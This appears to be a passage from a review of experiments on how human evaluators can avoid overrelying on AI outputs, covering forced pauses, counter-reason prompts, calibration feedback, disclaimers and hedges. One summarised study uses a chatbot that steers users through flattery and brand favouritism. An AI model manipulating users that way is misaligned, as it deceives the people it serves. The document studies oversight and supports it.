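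Holding to a first answer also has a drawback, because participants kept their wrong answer 41% of the time when the AI correctly contradicted them. This added few errors because they seldom disagreed with a correct verdict, but less skilled people would do so more often.

The formula also explains why judging first may do little for an overseer who has no view. Suppose a rater can't follow a proof and guesses whether it is valid. The guess will differ from the AI's wrong conclusion about half the time. If the rater trusts the AI more than a guess and keeps the guess in only a fifth of those cases, they will reject 10% of the wrong proofs. A rater who can solve half of the problems, and keeps their answer on nine-tenths of those, catches 45% of the wrong proofs from these problems alone.

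Overseers could commit to their own answer for just part of the output. A programmer could write down what a function should return for one awkward input before reading the AI's code, and an event planner could list the essential bookings before opening the AI's plan. The list would help with omissions, which participants in Colombatto and colleagues' study had a lot of trouble with. These suggestions are untested, but they would take much less time than doing the task twice.

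Forced pauses have also failed outright. Vejandla and co-authors (2026, *Scientific Reports*) tested three of them in a study of psychiatric emergencies. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), the 373 participants judged the risk of violence, and none of the pauses reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition. This may be because a patient's risk of violence is not visible in the way that rice on a plate is. A participant who shares the AI's bias would also reach the same verdict independently, so judging first would produce no disagreement.

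### Advice on request

Letting people ask for advice assumes that they know when they need it. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 80 people judged pairs of faces with the AI's verdict either shown from the start or hidden until they pressed a key. When it was hidden, they pressed the key on 27% of the pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. People did slightly better with automatic advice when the AI was right and slightly better with advice on request when it was wrong, but the second difference was not significant.

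People who asked for the verdict agreed with it more often than people who saw it automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure and had no firm view of their own. A request button therefore protects overseers from wrong advice on items they feel sure about, but they may be even more likely to accept it on items that puzzle them.

A further 77 participants always saw the verdict but could ask for a score showing how similar the AI had found the two faces. They asked for it on 20% of the pairs where the verdict was wrong and 12% of those where it was right, which suggests that their doubt was slightly better than chance at picking out errors. The score didn't make them more accurate overall. When people asked for it, they agreed with the verdict less often than when they didn't ask or saw the score automatically. The score was only a percentage and didn't show which features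 matched. Their doubt might have been more useful if asking had given them something they could check.

### Holding back part of the explanation

Another approach is to show the AI's suggestion immediately but make people complete the reasoning. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tried this in two studies (*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 2025). In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial explanation or none.

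Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. On tasks like these, people can use an explanation to check the suggestion. Someone who sees every link in a proposed route can add up the lengths, whereas someone who sees half the links has to work out the rest. Leaving out part of an explanation may encourage people to think, but it also removes information they could have used to find the mistake.

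People with a high need for cognition again benefited more. A later workshop paper, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026), adds that participants engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to solve the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. Overseers are therefore least likely to engage with a partial explanation when an output is beyond their ability, which is when help matters most for scalable oversight.

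### Is it the pause or the question?

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people interpret data, expressed disappointment with this kind of research in a 2022 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. If interrupting people is enough to improve their decisions, Hullman argued, researchers were probably wrong to assume that those people were already thinking. A finding that people do better when they stop to think also doesn't explain why they weren't thinking before, and different people may have different reasons. It is harder to help someone who reasons carefully from a mistaken belief, because a pause gives that person more time to reach the same conclusion.

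Face matching and psychiatric judgment support the last point, since a forced pause does little about a mistake that the person would have made alone. One commenter replied that interruptions are harder than they sound, recalling a 45-minute drive to work spent on autopilot. The best answer to Hullman's doubts is another comment, apparently by Hullman, which treats the forced pause as a baseline. Researchers can use a plain interruption to measure how much people gain simply from paying attention, then judge a more elaborate aid by how much it adds.

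Two 2026 experiments allow part of this comparison. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising council minutes. They planted an error in three of the five plans (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) and carried it through to the draft. Participants judged how ready the work was before and after their group's assigned activity. One group chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in proposing it. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

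Identifying an assumption reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental workload. Answering both questions brought no clear further benefit and may have been worse. Both questions interrupted people, so the difference between them suggests that the content of the question mattered as well as the pause. But users considered the what-if question more helpful, so an organisation that chose prompts based on overseers' preferences might pick the less effective one.

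Apart from a warm-up exercise, each participant saw only one plan without a planted error, so the experiment was a poor test of whether the questions also made people reject sound plans. None of the three designs in the meal experiment by Buçinca's team required users to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues write that the team required this. The meal experiment's results are therefore not evidence for such a prompt.

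*AI Watchdog* provides the other comparison. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example through flattery or by favouring a brand. People without protection followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. Those warned at the moment of steering followed 53.7%, and those who also had to write a response to the warning followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but it found no evidence that requiring a written response made the warning more useful.

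### The price of a pause

If overseers approve 100 outputs a day, a 30-second wait before each one takes 50 minutes. By the rule for worthwhile checks, the wait is worthwhile only if e × s × L exceeds t. In the meal experiment, forced pauses stopped people from following 16 more of every 100 wrong suggestions, so s is about 0.16. If 25% of outputs are wrong, as in that experiment, a half-minute wait is worthwhile when a false approval wastes more than about 13 minutes of work. If 2% are wrong, a false approval has to waste more than 156 minutes. These estimates leave out any right outputs that overseers reject because of the pause. Judging first would usually take longer than half a minute.

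Users spend some of a forced pause dealing with the interface. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) gave 24 people short writing tasks and six chatbots that each added an obstacle to every exchange. One made users draft their own answer before it replied. Another showed its answer only while they held down four keys with both hands, and a third hid its answer after 15 seconds. The fourth required prompts of at least 20 words, the fifth replied in single sentences, and the sixth answered only with questions.

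All six obstacles increased people's workload and the time they took, and made them feel that the writing was more their own. Chen and Gero did not measure whether people accepted fewer wrong answers, and a feeling of ownership could even make an overseer less critical. The obstacles helped when the extra effort went into working out or interpreting an answer and got in the way when it went into satisfying the constraint, which is the more useful finding for oversight. Before testing, Chen and Gero had dropped designs with a long wait because a lockout mid-conversation risked feeling like a punishment.

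Employers may not accept the delay either. De Jong points out that workplaces that reward speed leave little room for reflection, and that a competitor can offer the same AI without the delay. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects people to abandon demanding systems for routine decisions but thinks professionals in medicine or law may tolerate them.

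Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest pauses only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. If software could select a group of outputs of which 10% were wrong, the half-minute wait would be worthwhile for that group once a false approval wasted more than about 31 minutes, a fifth of the threshold for outputs in general. But the software would have to pick up errors that look convincing, and selecting outputs by the AI's own uncertainty would miss the errors it makes with high confidence.

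## Asking evaluators why they might be wrong

Asking evaluators what could be wrong with their verdict can give them a reason to doubt it, whereas a pause only gives them time to. Psychologists tried such questions on quiz-takers decades before people began reviewing language model outputs.

### Listing reasons against an answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people are overconfident because they look for evidence that supports their chosen answer and neglect the rest. The researchers gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten questions, participants chose an answer and stated how likely it was to be correct, from 50% to 100%. For the next ten, they first listed every reason they could find for and against each answer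 and rated the strength of each reason.

| | Ordinary instructions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Mean confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Overconfidence fell by about two-thirds. More of that drop came from extra correct answers than from lower confidence, although the rise in correct answers was not statistically significant on its own. The method was slow, at about three minutes per question. Everyone listed reasons in the second half, so practice could have contributed to the improvement.

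A second experiment required much less of its 200 participants. They chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then stated their confidence. The calibration error in the table is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers at that confidence level.

| Reasons requested | Overconfidence, without → with | Calibration error, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting the answer | 9.8 → 9.4 points | 0.020 → 0.018 |
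| One contradicting it | 7.4 → 5.2 points | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 points | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Calibration error improved significantly only among people who wrote a contradicting reason. Koriat and colleagues concluded that the improvement comes from contradicting reasons, and that people already think of supporting reasons unprompted. But calibration error fell by the same amount, 0.006, among people who wrote one reason of each kind, so the experiment is weak evidence that asking only for a contradicting reason works better. People also found that request hard to follow. Of the 66 people who received it, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

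The most important result for an overseer is that, in the first experiment, confidence rose with the strength of the first reason people gave for their chosen answer (r = 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason against it (r = −0.02). Koriat and colleagues infer that having to write counter-reasons lowers confidence in general, but that people still use their supporting reasons to decide which answers to be surest of. This resembles the effect of the distrust prompt in the earlier worked example. A measure of how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones doubled, from 0.009 to 0.018, but chance could explain the change.

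The result has also been hard to reproduce in two studies cited in *Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007), one of them by Fischhoff and a different co-author. Lawyers who listed reasons why they might miss their goals in a case were no better calibrated either. *Known Unknowns* (2015) still counts "consider the alternative" among the successful remedies for overconfidence, citing the 1980 paper.

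Sieck and colleagues tested another way to make people consider the neglected answer. Participants chose between two answers, then saw the question with each answer separately and judged how likely that answer was to be true, from 0% to 100%. Confidence and overconfidence fell in both experiments. Sieck and colleagues argue that people settle on the more familiar answer, build an explanation of why it is true and hardly look at the alternative, and that judging the alternative separately makes them build an explanation for it too. If an evaluator gives the AI's answer 80% and then, looking at a rival answer alone, gives it 60%, the total is 140% even though only one can be right. Dividing 80 by 140 lowers the AI's answer to 57%. With an open-ended output, though, someone would first have to write the rival answer.

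Some psychologists attribute much of the overconfidence seen in quizzes to researchers picking unusually tricky questions. Sieck and colleagues accept that this contributes but cite evidence that it is not the whole explanation. Overseers of AI may face similarly tricky cases in practice, since the errors that remain after training and testing tend to be less obvious. A person whose confidence is about right for ordinary text could then be overconfident about AI output without reasoning any worse than usual.

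### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared asking people a specific question with telling them to be fair. People who supported or opposed the death penalty read about two studies, one finding that it deterred murder and the other that it did not. People usually find more fault with the study that contradicts their view. Telling them to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference. Another group had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and this removed the bias. In a second experiment, considering the opposite had a similar advantage when people chose questions to test a hypothesis about someone's personality.

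The death-penalty experiment measured even-handedness, so it could not show that people reached more accurate conclusions. Its question is still attractive for oversight because evaluators can answer it without finding a flaw. A rater who reads an argument for option A can ask, "Would I accept this evidence if it supported option B?" The rater may answer no if the argument uses statistics without a source.

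Research on hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one would have predicted it, supports the same conclusion. According to Koriat and colleagues, neither urging people to work harder nor warning them about the bias reduced it, but having them write a short explanation of how the opposite outcome could have happened reduced it greatly.

Asking for too many such explanations can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) had people list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently, and listing ten increased hindsight bias. People seem to have found the task difficult and taken the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome had been likely. Similarly, an evaluator who must list ten flaws in a program and runs out after three may conclude that the program is sound.

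This suggests asking for one or two reasons, but even that may backfire when an error is very convincing. If a false answer is so well written that evaluators cannot think of a single objection, they could become surer of it than before. The prompt would then raise doubts only about clumsier outputs. This is a guess, because these experiments did not test polished errors, but it is a reason to test such prompts on hard errors before relying on them.

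### Thinking of the opposite, betting and feedback

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of calibrating confidence and then tested one of them with AI advice. Participants read eight facts about a person in the United States, such as age, occupation and years of education, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the comparison, 241 people worked without AI. They made ten predictions for practice, then twenty more in one of four groups:

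- The "think the opposite" group answered two questions before stating their confidence. They had to say which facts might favour the other prediction and what the most likely reason would be if their own prediction was wrong.
- The betting group could stake up to ten coins on each prediction, with 200 coins worth $1.
- The feedback group first made twenty additional predictions. After each one they learned the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and at the end they saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy. They then did the main task without feedback.
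- The control group only made predictions and stated their confidence.

Ma's team measured calibration error in a slightly different way from Koriat's. They sorted each person's answers into bands by confidence and calculated:

expected calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × |accuracy in the band − mean confidence in the band|)

Thinking of the opposite and feedback both reduced this error compared with the control group, but betting did not. The reduction may not mean that people became less confident, because all three groups also made more accurate predictions than the control group, and an overconfident person who gets more answers right becomes better calibrated without feeling any more doubt. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of predictions that people got wrong with high confidence.

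The bets were poorly suited to measuring or correcting confidence. A correct prediction won as many coins as a wrong one lost, so anyone who thought their answer was more likely right than wrong should have staked the maximum, whether they were 55% sure or 95% sure. A payment based on the Brier score avoids this. For example, evaluators could earn 1 − (confidence − outcome)² dollars per verdict, where the outcome is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone whose verdicts are right 70% of the time would then earn an average of 79 cents by reporting 70% confidence and 75 cents by reporting 90%. Honest reporting pays best, but the four-cent difference shows that the incentive can be weak.

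People judged their own calibration poorly. The control group was the worst calibrated, but it rated its confidence as more appropriate than the "think the opposite" and feedback groups rated theirs. People found thinking of the opposite more complex and mentally demanding than the other methods, and they tended to like it less. Ma and colleagues therefore used only feedback in their last experiment. They did not test how thinking of the opposite or betting affects reliance on AI.

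In that experiment, 117 people made a prediction, stated their confidence, saw an AI's prediction with its confidence, and then decided. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 cases. About half of the participants had been through the feedback session beforehand.

| Measure | Effect of the feedback session |
|---|---|
| Calibration error before seeing the advice | Lower |
| Accuracy before seeing the advice | Higher |
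| Final accuracy | Higher |
| Underreliance (wrong final answer when the AI was right) | Lower |
| Overreliance (wrong final answer when the AI was wrong) | No significant change |
| Accuracy when person and AI first disagreed | No significant change |

The feedback improved confidence but did not protect people from wrong advice. Even the drop in underreliance may have little to do with how they treated the AI. The feedback group had practised on twenty more cases with the answers supplied, and its members were right 78% of the time before seeing any advice, slightly more often than the AI. People who are right more often at the start will also be right more often at the end. Accuracy after a disagreement depends less on initial accuracy, and it did not clearly improve.

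When people disagreed with the AI, feedback did make them more likely to side with whichever party was more confident. That helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy and caused more errors when it was not. Only one of the AI's twenty predictions was both confident and wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about the errors that overseers most need to catch.

### Does the feedback last?

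Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, used the same income task and nearly the same feedback. In their first study, 128 people made twenty predictions each, with feedback after every one, and were right 61% of the time. Cau and Spano called people well calibrated if their average confidence was within five percentage points of their accuracy. By that rule, 116 were overconfident, 11 well calibrated and one underconfident. But twenty answers are too few to apply the rule reliably. If someone is right about 60% of the time, chance alone typically moves their score by 11 points, twice the allowed gap. An organisation that used such a short test to classify its raters would often make mistakes.

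In the second study, 159 people went through the feedback session, saw a summary of their calibration, and made twenty more predictions. A third worked without AI. Another third answered first and then saw an AI's prediction and confidence. The rest had "personalised" assistance, which varied with their calibration. Nearly everyone in this last group saw the AI's high-confidence predictions immediately and its low-confidence ones only after answering.

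| | No AI | Answer first, then see the AI | Personalised AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, feedback session → main task | 62.3% → 60.4% | 62.9% → 70.3% | 60.7% → 67.1% |
| Overconfident people out of 53, feedback session → main task | 42 → 44 | 49 → 25 | 49 → 34 |

People who continued without AI were just as overconfident after the feedback as during it. The study had no group without feedback, so it does not directly contradict Ma's comparison. Any benefit may also have come in the first few predictions. Koriat and colleagues describe an earlier training study in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people feedback after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. Almost all the improvement came after the first session, and it did not carry over to questions with different content. People seem to have learned to report lower confidence numbers. Cau and Spano also cite work by Martin and co-authors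 in which two kinds of feedback did not reduce overconfidence.

The groups with AI became better calibrated, but mainly by agreeing with it. Among the overconfident participants who answered first, the final decision matched the AI's 89% of the time when it was right and 86% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.15, which means the participants barely distinguished the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The AI was right three-quarters of the time and its stated confidence was accurate, so people who copied both became more accurate and better calibrated without evaluating anything, and an organisation that tracked only its overseers' calibration would have recorded this as a success.

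Cau and Spano also measured two traits. People with a high need for cognition estimated their own accuracy higher than others did (72% against 66%) but were no more accurate. Actively open-minded thinking is the tendency to weigh evidence against a favoured belief and to consider other people's opinions carefully. People who scored high on it were more accurate in the main task (68% against 63%). When they had AI advice, they followed more of the right advice (89% against 80%) but also tended to follow more of the wrong advice (86% against 74%). Their openness to advice seems to have helped because the AI was usually right, but it would be a poor trait in someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

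### Showing people their own mistakes

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested a tutorial on people's own errors. The study concerned the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who do badly at a task overestimate how well they did. Its 249 participants answered sets of six, four and six multiple-choice questions about short arguments. On each question, they gave an answer, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. For half of the participants, the middle four questions were a tutorial, which gave the right answer and explained why it was right and why the participant's own choice was wrong. After each set of six, participants estimated how many they had got right.

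People who overestimated their first score had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who estimated it accurately. He et al. conclude that overestimating oneself leads to underreliance on the AI. But underreliance could also cause overestimation, because the score included the effect of the advice. Someone who rejected good advice scored lower, and a lower score can turn an accurate estimate into an overestimate.

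After the tutorial, people who had misjudged their first score were off by an average of 1.14 questions on their second, instead of 1.67. The tutorial's effect on reliance depended on whether they had first overestimated or underestimated their score.

| First six questions → last six | People who had overestimated (50) | People who had underestimated (37) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
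| Relative AI reliance | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Relative self-reliance | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |

The losses among underestimators met the study's strict standard for significance, but the gains among overestimators did not. He and colleagues suggest that underestimators felt superior to the AI after the tutorial.

A simpler explanation, regression to the mean, could account for much of the pattern. Luck has a large effect on a six-question test, so people who scored higher than they expected had often been lucky, and people who scored lower had often been unlucky. That luck doesn't carry over to the next six questions, so both groups' scores move towards the average, which was 57% in this experiment. Regression to the mean would also make people's estimates look better the second time, since the analysis picked out those who had been most wrong the first time.

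The researchers randomly assigned people to have the tutorial or not, so comparing the two groups avoids the problem. On the last six questions, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or on any measure of reliance. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect such a tutorial to help overseers, and less reason than the table suggests to fear that it harms the modest ones.

### Does self-doubt lead to checking or to deference?

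An evaluator who thinks "I could be wrong" can respond by looking for evidence or by leaving the decision to the AI, depending partly on the verdict they were about to give. Doubt about an approval is a reason to look for a flaw in the output, but doubt about a rejection suggests that the output may be fine, and the easiest response is then to approve it.

Suppose an evaluator is 95% sure that an answer is wrong, while the AI reports 90% confidence in it. Asking the evaluator why they might be wrong lowers their confidence to 85%. If they follow whichever party is more confident, as Ma's participants increasingly did after feedback, they will now approve the answer instead of rejecting it. If the answer is wrong, the question has led them to approve an error they had already spotted.

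The experiments mostly suggest that people who doubt their own judgment defer to the AI. After calibration feedback, people underrelied on the AI less but overrelied on it as much as before. In Kokje and colleagues' experiment, the face matchers who asked for the AI's verdict were also especially likely to agree with it. In most of these tasks, though, an unsure person could only defer. People predicting a stranger's income, for example, couldn't look up the tax return. None of the calibration experiments measured whether doubtful people check more when they can, so their results may not apply to a rater with the passage on the screen or a programmer who can run a test.

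Until someone tests this, it seems safer to ask evaluators why the answer might be wrong than why they themselves might be wrong. Both questions prompt an evaluator who is inclined to approve the answer to look for flaws in it. But if the evaluator is inclined to reject the answer, asking why they might be wrong prompts them to look for reasons to accept it.

### Provocations and devil's advocates

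Evaluators who can't think of an objection could get one from an AI. A provocation is a short text that criticises an AI's suggestion or proposes an alternative to it. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It Makes You Think*, had 24 people draw up shortlists with AI help, with or without provocations, and found that the provocations could prompt critical thinking. The study was too small to establish whether provocations lead people to accept fewer wrong suggestions.

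*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test, in which 204 people judged whether statements about divisive subjects were logically valid. Some received an AI's explanation of its verdict, and others received the same information as a question. The questions helped people recognise flawed statements more than the explanations did. But the AI was always right, so its questions always led towards the truth, whereas a fallible AI will sometimes raise a clever doubt about a correct answer.

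Another remedy for overconfidence listed in *Known Unknowns* is to appoint someone in a team as devil's advocate, to argue against a proposal whatever its merits. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave this role to a language model in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. Groups made decisions with the help of an AI's recommendation, and the devil's advocate objected either to that recommendation or to the group's majority view. The researchers found evidence that objecting to the AI's recommendation could help groups rely on it more appropriately, which is consistent with the argument for directing evaluators' doubt at the AI's output.

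When a devil's advocate objects to every output, the presence of an objection doesn't help evaluators tell right outputs from wrong ones. The objections can help only if they are better when the output is wrong and evaluators can notice the difference. Otherwise they make evaluators stricter with everything. Evaluators may also start to ignore them. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that someone who plays devil's advocate stimulates less original thinking in a group than someone who really disagrees, and evaluators have even less reason to think an automatic objection is sincere.

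### A sequence of questions for an evaluator

Suppose an AI summarises a lease and states that the tenant may leave with 30 days' notice. The evaluator has the lease but has not read all of it. The following prompts would take them from a first impression to a decision.

| Step | Prompt | Example answer | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial probability | "Would you approve this? How likely is it to be correct, from 0% to 100%?" | "Yes, 85%." | Some. In quiz experiments, choosing an answer before stating a probability reduced overconfidence. Untested as a safeguard against false approvals. |
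| 2. Strongest reason it is wrong | "Suppose it is wrong. What is the most likely mistake, and where?" | "The 30 days may come from the clause on renewal." | Mixed. Counter-reasons improved calibration in two studies without AI, but other researchers had trouble reproducing the older result. |
| 3. Evidence | "What would you find if that mistake were there? Look for it." | "The clause on termination would give a different number." | None of these experiments tested it. The theory of metacognitive conflict favours it. |
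| 4. Revised probability | "How likely is it to be correct now?" | "5%. The clause gives 60 days." | Untested after a check of this kind. |

In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, asking people to identify an assumption behind a step in an AI's plan reduced overreliance. This is the closest evidence from AI oversight for the second step, though the question also pointed people to a particular place in the output. None of the experiments tested all four steps together, and the first step might even do harm if evaluators feel committed to the number they gave.

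The third step matters most because it is the only one that brings in new information, but it can also add to overconfidence. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which people read a case study in four parts and answered questions about it after each. Their confidence rose with every part, but their accuracy did not rise significantly, and by the end more than 90% of them were overconfident. An evaluator who rereads the whole lease without knowing what to look for may likewise feel thorough without judging the AI's output any better. The prompt therefore has evaluators state what they expect to find before they start searching.

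If the search finds nothing wrong, the evaluator should become more confident, but only as far as the check deserves. Let p be the initial probability that the output is right, and s the chance that the check would have exposed an error if there was one. Assuming that the check never condemns a right output:

revised probability = p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × (1 − s)]

Suppose an evaluator is 85% confident that a summary is correct, then checks it and finds no errors. If the check would expose half of all errors, the evaluator can justify 92% confidence. If it would expose only a tenth of them, the evaluator can justify only 86%. If a false approval is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct summary, the evaluator should approve only above 91%, so only the first check is enough for approval. Both checks may still leave the evaluator with the same feeling of having looked.

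## Warnings, uncertainty marks and explanations attached to the output

Every step in that sequence takes the evaluator's time. Designers can instead change the text the evaluator reads by adding a warning, marking doubtful words, softening the wording or attaching an explanation. Some of these changes take almost no effort, and chatbots already display permanent notices with instructions to check the answers.

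### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a withheld answer

Bo and colleagues compared three such changes in one experiment with 400 people, three of whom they later excluded. Each participant got two difficult logic questions from the law-school admission test, with five options each, and photographs of two jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. They answered alone, saw advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. They could earn a bonus for a correct answer at either stage. A control group saw the plain advice, and three other groups saw altered versions of it:

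- The disclaimer group saw the same advice followed by a fixed sentence, which began "Remember to verify this information" and added that the model might not know the full context.
- The highlighting group saw the advice with uncertain words marked in red and slightly uncertain ones in pink.
- The withheld-answer group saw the reasoning without the conclusion. For the jars, the advice stopped just before the last step of the calculation.

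On the logic questions, participants were right 36.0% of the time before the advice and 46.1% after it. They would have reached 62.1% if they had given the correct answer whenever either their own first answer or the AI's was right. They would have scored about 50% by copying the AI every time, because half of the advice was correct. None of the three changes made a significant difference to accuracy, but they affected which advice people followed. The d′ values in the table are estimates from the first two rows.

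| Logic questions | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Withheld answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Appropriate Reliance Ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| d′ | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

With highlighting, people followed less of both the right and the wrong advice, and they were hardly better at telling the two apart. Only the disclaimer group had a significantly higher ratio than the control group (p = 0.04).

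This result is strange because the disclaimer was the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so it couldn't help readers tell which advice to doubt. It may have prompted some of them to return to the question and check the AI's argument themselves. They could not do the same for the jars, because nobody can count hidden beans in a photograph, and there the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio. The result could also be due to chance. Bo and colleagues compared this ratio with the control group's twelve times, three for the logic questions and nine for the jars, so one result at p = 0.04 is weak evidence.

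In the jar task, withholding the AI's final number made people less likely to rely on the AI, whether its advice was good or bad. If any movement towards the AI's number counts as reliance, reliance on good advice fell from 91% to 67% of cases, and reliance on bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. People's ability to tell good advice from bad, measured by d′, was about 0.3 with or without the final number. People had to finish the calculation to find out what the AI recommended, and some may have decided it wasn't worth the effort.

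Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after the advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they adopted bad advice or rejected good advice than when they chose correctly. Within individual groups, this pattern was significant only for highlighting. In the disclaimer group, however, people who adopted the AI's answer gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right.

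The highlighting may have failed because it measured the probability of each word rather than the truth of each claim. The software marked a word in red if the model had given it a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. A model can split probability between "so" and "therefore" while giving a false premise a very high probability. The marks then draw attention to harmless words, and the reader may take the unmarked premise as confirmed. Bo and colleagues told participants what the colours meant but not how the software chose the words.

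The experiment probably understates how much people rely on AI in ordinary use. Everyone had to answer first, which itself forced them to pause. The two bonuses also gave people a reason to hedge by giving different answers at the two stages.

### Hedged wording

A hedge is a warning within the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong. For two groups, the researchers added hedges to half the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

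| | No AI | Plain AI answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Based the answer on their own internet search | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. An exploratory analysis attributed the gain to people accepting fewer wrong answers. But the gain only brought their accuracy back to roughly that of people who looked things up without AI.

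The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was no evidence that an answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have worked by making people check the answers. In the first-person group, people did their own search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. They were about equally accurate on both kinds (75.7% and 73.6%), which suggests that the hedges made them warier of the whole system. This wariness was useful because the AI was wrong half the time and people could easily search the internet. If the AI had been wrong once in fifty answers, most of the extra searches would only have confirmed that it was right.

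Kim and colleagues offer only weak evidence for preferring first-person hedges, though they stress that wording matters. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect, lowering agreement from 84.7% for unhedged answers to 70.9% for hedged ones. The first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not a significant change. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, so a company might hesitate to adopt them.

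### Passing on what the model can tell about its own errors

A hedge would be more informative if it appeared mainly on answers that were likely to be wrong. Language models have some of the information needed for this. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users normally never see. They also showed people the question and the model's explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The table shows how well the model's confidence and people's confidence each separated right answers from wrong ones, measured as the area under the ROC curve.

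| | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple-choice questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' explanations therefore gave readers little of the information available in the probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

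In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in answers with short ones, and least confident when they saw only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is A." The extra text did not help them pick out errors, as the area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence.

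The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, so that the model wrote "I am not sure" only when it gave its answer a low probability. They used only the judgments in which the wording already matched. In these, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the original explanations. Readers' own answers did not become more accurate, because people who doubted the model usually had no better answer. An overseer who only has to approve or reject an output does not need a better answer, so matched wording could be more useful for oversight than for answering questions.

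Li and Steyvers tested how much people gain from a confidence score that separates right advice from wrong. In their dot-counting experiment, each participant worked with one of five simulated AIs for 100 rounds. In each round, participants saw the AI's answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100, and they learned the right answer after the round.

| AI's accuracy | How well its confidence separated right from wrong (area under the curve) | People's accuracy, before → after advice |
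|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% → 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% → 69% |
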